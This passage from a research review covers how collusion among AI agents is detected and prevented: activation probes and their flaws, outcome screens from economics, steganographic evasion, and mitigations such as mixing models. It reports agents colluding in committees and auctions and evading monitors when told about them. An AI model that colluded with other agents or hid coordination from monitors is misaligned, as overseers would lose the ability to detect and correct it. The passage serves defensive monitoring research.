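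The monitor is trained only on normal exchanges, so it needs no examples of collusion. It checks whether the activations passed between two agents are unusual, then whether they changed the receiver's bid, by comparing that bid with one from a matched case in which the signal was harmless or never arrived. The average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents were the same model and 0.854 when they were different models. Checking only for unusual activations gave 0.758 and 0.628, so much of the monitor's performance depends on the comparison with a matched case.

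These scores combine two kinds of coordination. In the explicit kind, the cartel's intent appeared openly in text. In the coded kind, the researchers had prepared a fixed code, and they told the receiver that a private signal was coming and that it should work out the strategy behind it. Neither kind is tacit. In tacit coordination, agents match without sending a signal, so a monitor that works by examining signals has nothing to examine.

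### What the probes respond to

The main criticism of this research, made by Mohsin and Rahman (2026) in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, is that the published probes mostly detect that an agent has received orders to collude, whether or not it decides to follow them. In the Oxford committees, every colluder had secret orders and no honest agent did. Rose and colleagues asked all four agents the same final question so that the probe couldn't use differences in wording, but the colluders' earlier instructions still contained the orders, which could affect the activations.

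Mohsin and Rahman reused the Oxford cases in 2,500 new committee runs and added honest agents that resemble colluders. Some receive the colluders' orders but refuse them. Others coordinate in a private channel for an honest reason, or openly state which option they prefer. In some groups, the agents receive the orders and can choose whether to follow them.

They found three pitfalls, one of which concerns timing. If researchers count only successful collusion and score a run after the vote, the data already include the result of the vote. A simple rule that flags any group with a vote for the colluders' option scored 0.990. Before the vote, the rule has no result to check. Language models that read the discussion scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it.

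The orders themselves are a more serious problem, because a probe trained by the Oxford method could not tell colluders from agents that had refused the same orders (0.46, about the same as guessing). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published detector, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The remaining pitfall is in comparing probes with monitors that read text. A probe that beats text monitors here may simply have access to orders that they can't see. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Even when given everything each agent had argued for in each round, a text-based monitor caught only 5% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

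Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better probes. They trained one on colluders and a wide range of honest agents, including refusers. They trained the other only on agents that had the same prompt and made their own choice, so it could not use the orders to separate them.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
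| The same, with the orders deleted | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined against those who declined | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 19% |

For the second row, they deleted the orders and private messages from the agents' context and ran the agents' public messages through the model again. The probe's score fell from 1.00 to 0.61, which suggests that it had mostly been detecting the orders, or the note that told refusers they had declined. Deleting text also gives a probe unfamiliar input, which might lower its score for unrelated reasons, but the other probe kept more of its signal after the same deletion. In a code-review task and with two other models, the score after deletion was between 0.75 and 0.80.

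The activations seem to partly reflect the agent's own decision, but the probe that detects it catches only 19% of attempts to collude. Adding several kinds of honest agents to its training data raised this to 45%, while adding more examples of agents that chose to collude didn't help. The probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents that had agreed on something in private.

Agents that coordinate silently of their own accord have no orders to collude, so a probe would lose the strongest part of its signal. A test by Mohsin and Rahman gives some hope that a probe could still detect them. They trained collusive behaviour into the weights of some agents and never mentioned it in a prompt. The probe trained with refusers separated these agents from others trained similarly on honest replies, with a score of 0.995, but at its usual threshold it also flagged 21% to 28% of honest groups.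 The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the colluding groups. The researchers warn that both probes may have detected traces of the training text instead of a goal.

The main probe scored 0.50 on collusion that nobody had asked for, in runs released by Shi and her co-authors. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Rose and colleagues that almost no agent mentioned collusion, because they generated their own runs and searched the agents' justifications and reflections, not the messages between agents.

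Monitoring activations may also create some of the same pressure as monitoring text. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor could see both their messages and their internal state, the share of collusion attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade it, the share fell to 55%. Most of the drop came from lower scores across all agents, so resetting the threshold reversed much of it. Nobody has yet tested agents trained to beat these probes.

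### When copies don't think of each other

All of these probes test for signs of a joint plan in the agents, but copies of a model can act alike without one. Suppose 100 copies separately get the same programming task, which contains a loophole. Each copy notices the loophole and uses it without seeing the others or considering that they might exist.

Each copy's activations depend only on the weights, its own prompt and the random choices made as it writes, so running the other 99 copies doesn't affect them. A probe calculates its score from those activations, so researchers couldn't train it to distinguish a copy in a matching group from one working alone, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Comparing the copies with each other wouldn't help either, because 100 copies doing honest work would also have very similar activations.

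A probe for cheating by single agents might still catch all 100 copies, because each is breaking a rule. It could not find coordination, because the copies are not coordinating in Schelling's sense. Rose and colleagues also exclude this case from their definition of collusion, which requires agents to communicate, even if only by observing what others have done.

Whether agents share an aim or only a habit matters to a developer because the remedies differ, even though the harm can be the same. If one copy of a model writes a program with a flaw and another copy reviews it, the reviewer may miss the flaw because it would have written the program the same way. The check then fails just as it would if the two had conspired. When a developer closes a loophole, agents with a shared aim have a reason to look for another, whereas for agents that only share a habit, closing it should be enough,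 at least until the same habit leads them to another one.

A probe could have more success with copies that do think about each other. In the wiki quiz, a copy that needed an answer had to guess which page title another copy would use, and it might have represented that guess internally without writing it down. Researchers could look for such a signal using the naming games, but they would have to avoid a problem that Mohsin and Rahman found. A probe that compares copies told to match with copies told to name anything could succeed just by detecting the instruction. A fairer test would give every copy the same prompt, which would mention a partner and leave the copy free to match or not. None of the three studies tried this.

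Even a reliable probe of this kind would produce false alarms, because agents have good reasons to think about each other. For example, two copies honestly dividing up a job each have to consider what the other will do.

If training rewards copies of a model for making the same choice, they may come to do so out of habit, and a probe may find no thought of other copies when they choose. The agents with collusion trained into their weights are only partly comparable, because they were still actively pushing a committee towards the worse option.

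### Screening outcomes

A monitor can also judge agents by their results, as British commanders did when they ordered trench raids. Economists use statistical tests called screens to look for collusion in prices and bids.

*Deciding between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) developed a screen for collusion in bidding for construction contracts. Once known costs, such as materials, are accounted for, the remaining variation in one firm's bids should be unrelated to that in another's. If the two still move together, the firms may be colluding. Another screen looks for unusually stable prices. *A variance screen for collusion* (Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, 2006) found that when a cartel selling frozen perch to the US military collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled.

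Screens misclassify many tenders. Huber and Imhof (2019), in *Machine learning with screens for detecting bid-rigging cartels*, correctly classified more than 80% of Swiss construction tenders. Suppose a screen correctly classifies 80% of rigged tenders and 80% of honest ones, and 50 tenders in 1,000 are rigged. It flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones, so only about one flag in six is correct. That is accurate enough to choose where to investigate, but not to convict anyone.

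It is hard to know how AI agents behave when they are not coordinating. Bajari and Ye could treat firms as independent after accounting for their costs, but copies of a model are alike even when they have no reason to coordinate. A method that Rose and colleagues describe, but have not yet tested at scale, depends on knowing how innocent agents behave. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each observation, multiplies it by a number that averages no more than 1 if the agents are innocent. If it raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100, the chance that it ever flags innocent agents is at most 1%.

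In the naming games, for example, two copies gave the same answer 58% of the time when they had no reason to match and 72% of the time when they were rewarded for matching. A monitor can use these rates to multiply its score by 0.72/0.58, or 1.24, after each match and by 0.28/0.42, or 0.67, after each mismatch. If the pairs are independent, copies that are trying to match would typically trigger the alarm after about 110 pairs. For people, whose match rate rose from 14% to 31%, it would take about 50 pairs. A monitor that used the human rates on copies that weren't trying to match would raise a false alarm after about 13 pairs. For Gemma 3 27B, which agreed with itself 92% of the time in both conditions, the score would never change.

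The right baseline is therefore the same model doing the same task with no partner or no reason to match. Developers have an advantage over competition authorities because they can run a copy of the model alone as often as they like, while nobody can rerun a petrol market with only one company.

*Colosseum* (2026) uses this kind of comparison. It tested 19 models on the same cooperative tasks with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without mentioning or hinting at collusion. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates in Cooperative AI*, the framework measures how far the group falls short of the best joint result. The private channel reliably led to collusive talk but did not reliably help the pair act together. A monitor that read only their messages would have overestimated how much they achieved.

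A screen also has to measure the right behaviour. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* compares the 19 bluffing games before two players got their secret channel with the 31 games afterwards. The pair bluffed only slightly more often once they had the channel. They colluded mainly by not challenging each other, so a screen for bluffing would have missed most of the collusion. In the Oxford blackjack games, the useful measure was the correlation between a player's bets and the card count. It averaged 0.42 for the players receiving signals and was close to zero for everyone else. But it varied from −0.88 to 0.95 between games, partly because some pairs used their code badly, so one game would not be enough to judge a pair.

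The wiki incident shows how a screen can fail in both directions. Murtuza tested whether edits made to the same page at around the same time came from different agents more often than expected by chance. The test counts the pairs of edits by different agents, then compares that count with the counts obtained by shuffling the agents' names many times. The first version found strong evidence of coordination, but only because the program had already removed every pair of edits by the same agent. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different agents, so no shuffle could produce a higher count.

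After Murtuza corrected this, the result reversed, and edits close together came from the same agent more often than chance would predict. But the agents' messages, which anyone could read, showed that they were coordinating. One likely reason the test missed this is that an agent could often get help just by reading a page, which doesn't leave an edit. The corrected test worked as intended, but it measured something other than cooperation.

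Agents that know about a screen may also try to pass it. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) considers a monitor that sees only some of the agents' messages, tool use and timing. The colluders try to communicate as much as possible while keeping their behaviour statistically close to that of innocent agents. The closer they stay to normal behaviour, the less they can usually communicate. Copies that match by default don't face this trade-off, because they match by behaving normally.

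### Making matches less likely

Developers can also try to prevent coordination. Mixing different models lowered collusion in the wiki quiz, though often only slightly, and it does little against agents that can talk. The two colluders in the bluffing game came from different model families.

Mixing models may also make monitoring harder. The monitor in Kaur and colleagues' auctions scored lower for mixed pairs, which needed an adapter to translate one model's activations into the other's format. This problem may apply only to agents that exchange activations directly. A more general drawback is that a developer who mixes models can't use the best available model for all of the work.

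Giving copies different prompts takes fewer resources. Small changes to the notes in the wiki quiz shifted which title stood out, but such changes could make copies more alike or less alike, so a developer would have to test each one. Varied prompts can also make a probe raise more false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman found that honest agents with extra instructions scored higher than expected when the probe had not been trained on the wording, which produced more false alarms than the threshold was set to allow. Setting the threshold on wordings left out of the training data solved this.

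Another option is to tell agents to act independently. When Kaur and colleagues told all the agents in some auctions to do this, the share of very low bids from the cartel fell by 29.5 percentage points, but the overall pattern of bids moved only 2.9% of the way back to normal. When they instructed only selected cartel members, that share fell by 2 points. Replacing the hidden signals, or the decisions based on them, with those from a matched honest run was most effective, cutting the share by 47.3 points. This requires full access to the models and a harmless version of each decision to copy.

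Developers can also have copies choose at random from a list of options. This reduced agreement in the naming games to 12%, but it suits only choices where many answers are equally good, unlike a reviewer's verdict, which would be useless if picked at random.

A developer could use a different model only to review the work of the main model's copies. This would address shared habits where they do the most damage, without changing the model that does the main job. But the second model may be a weaker reviewer and miss flaws that a copy of the first would have caught.
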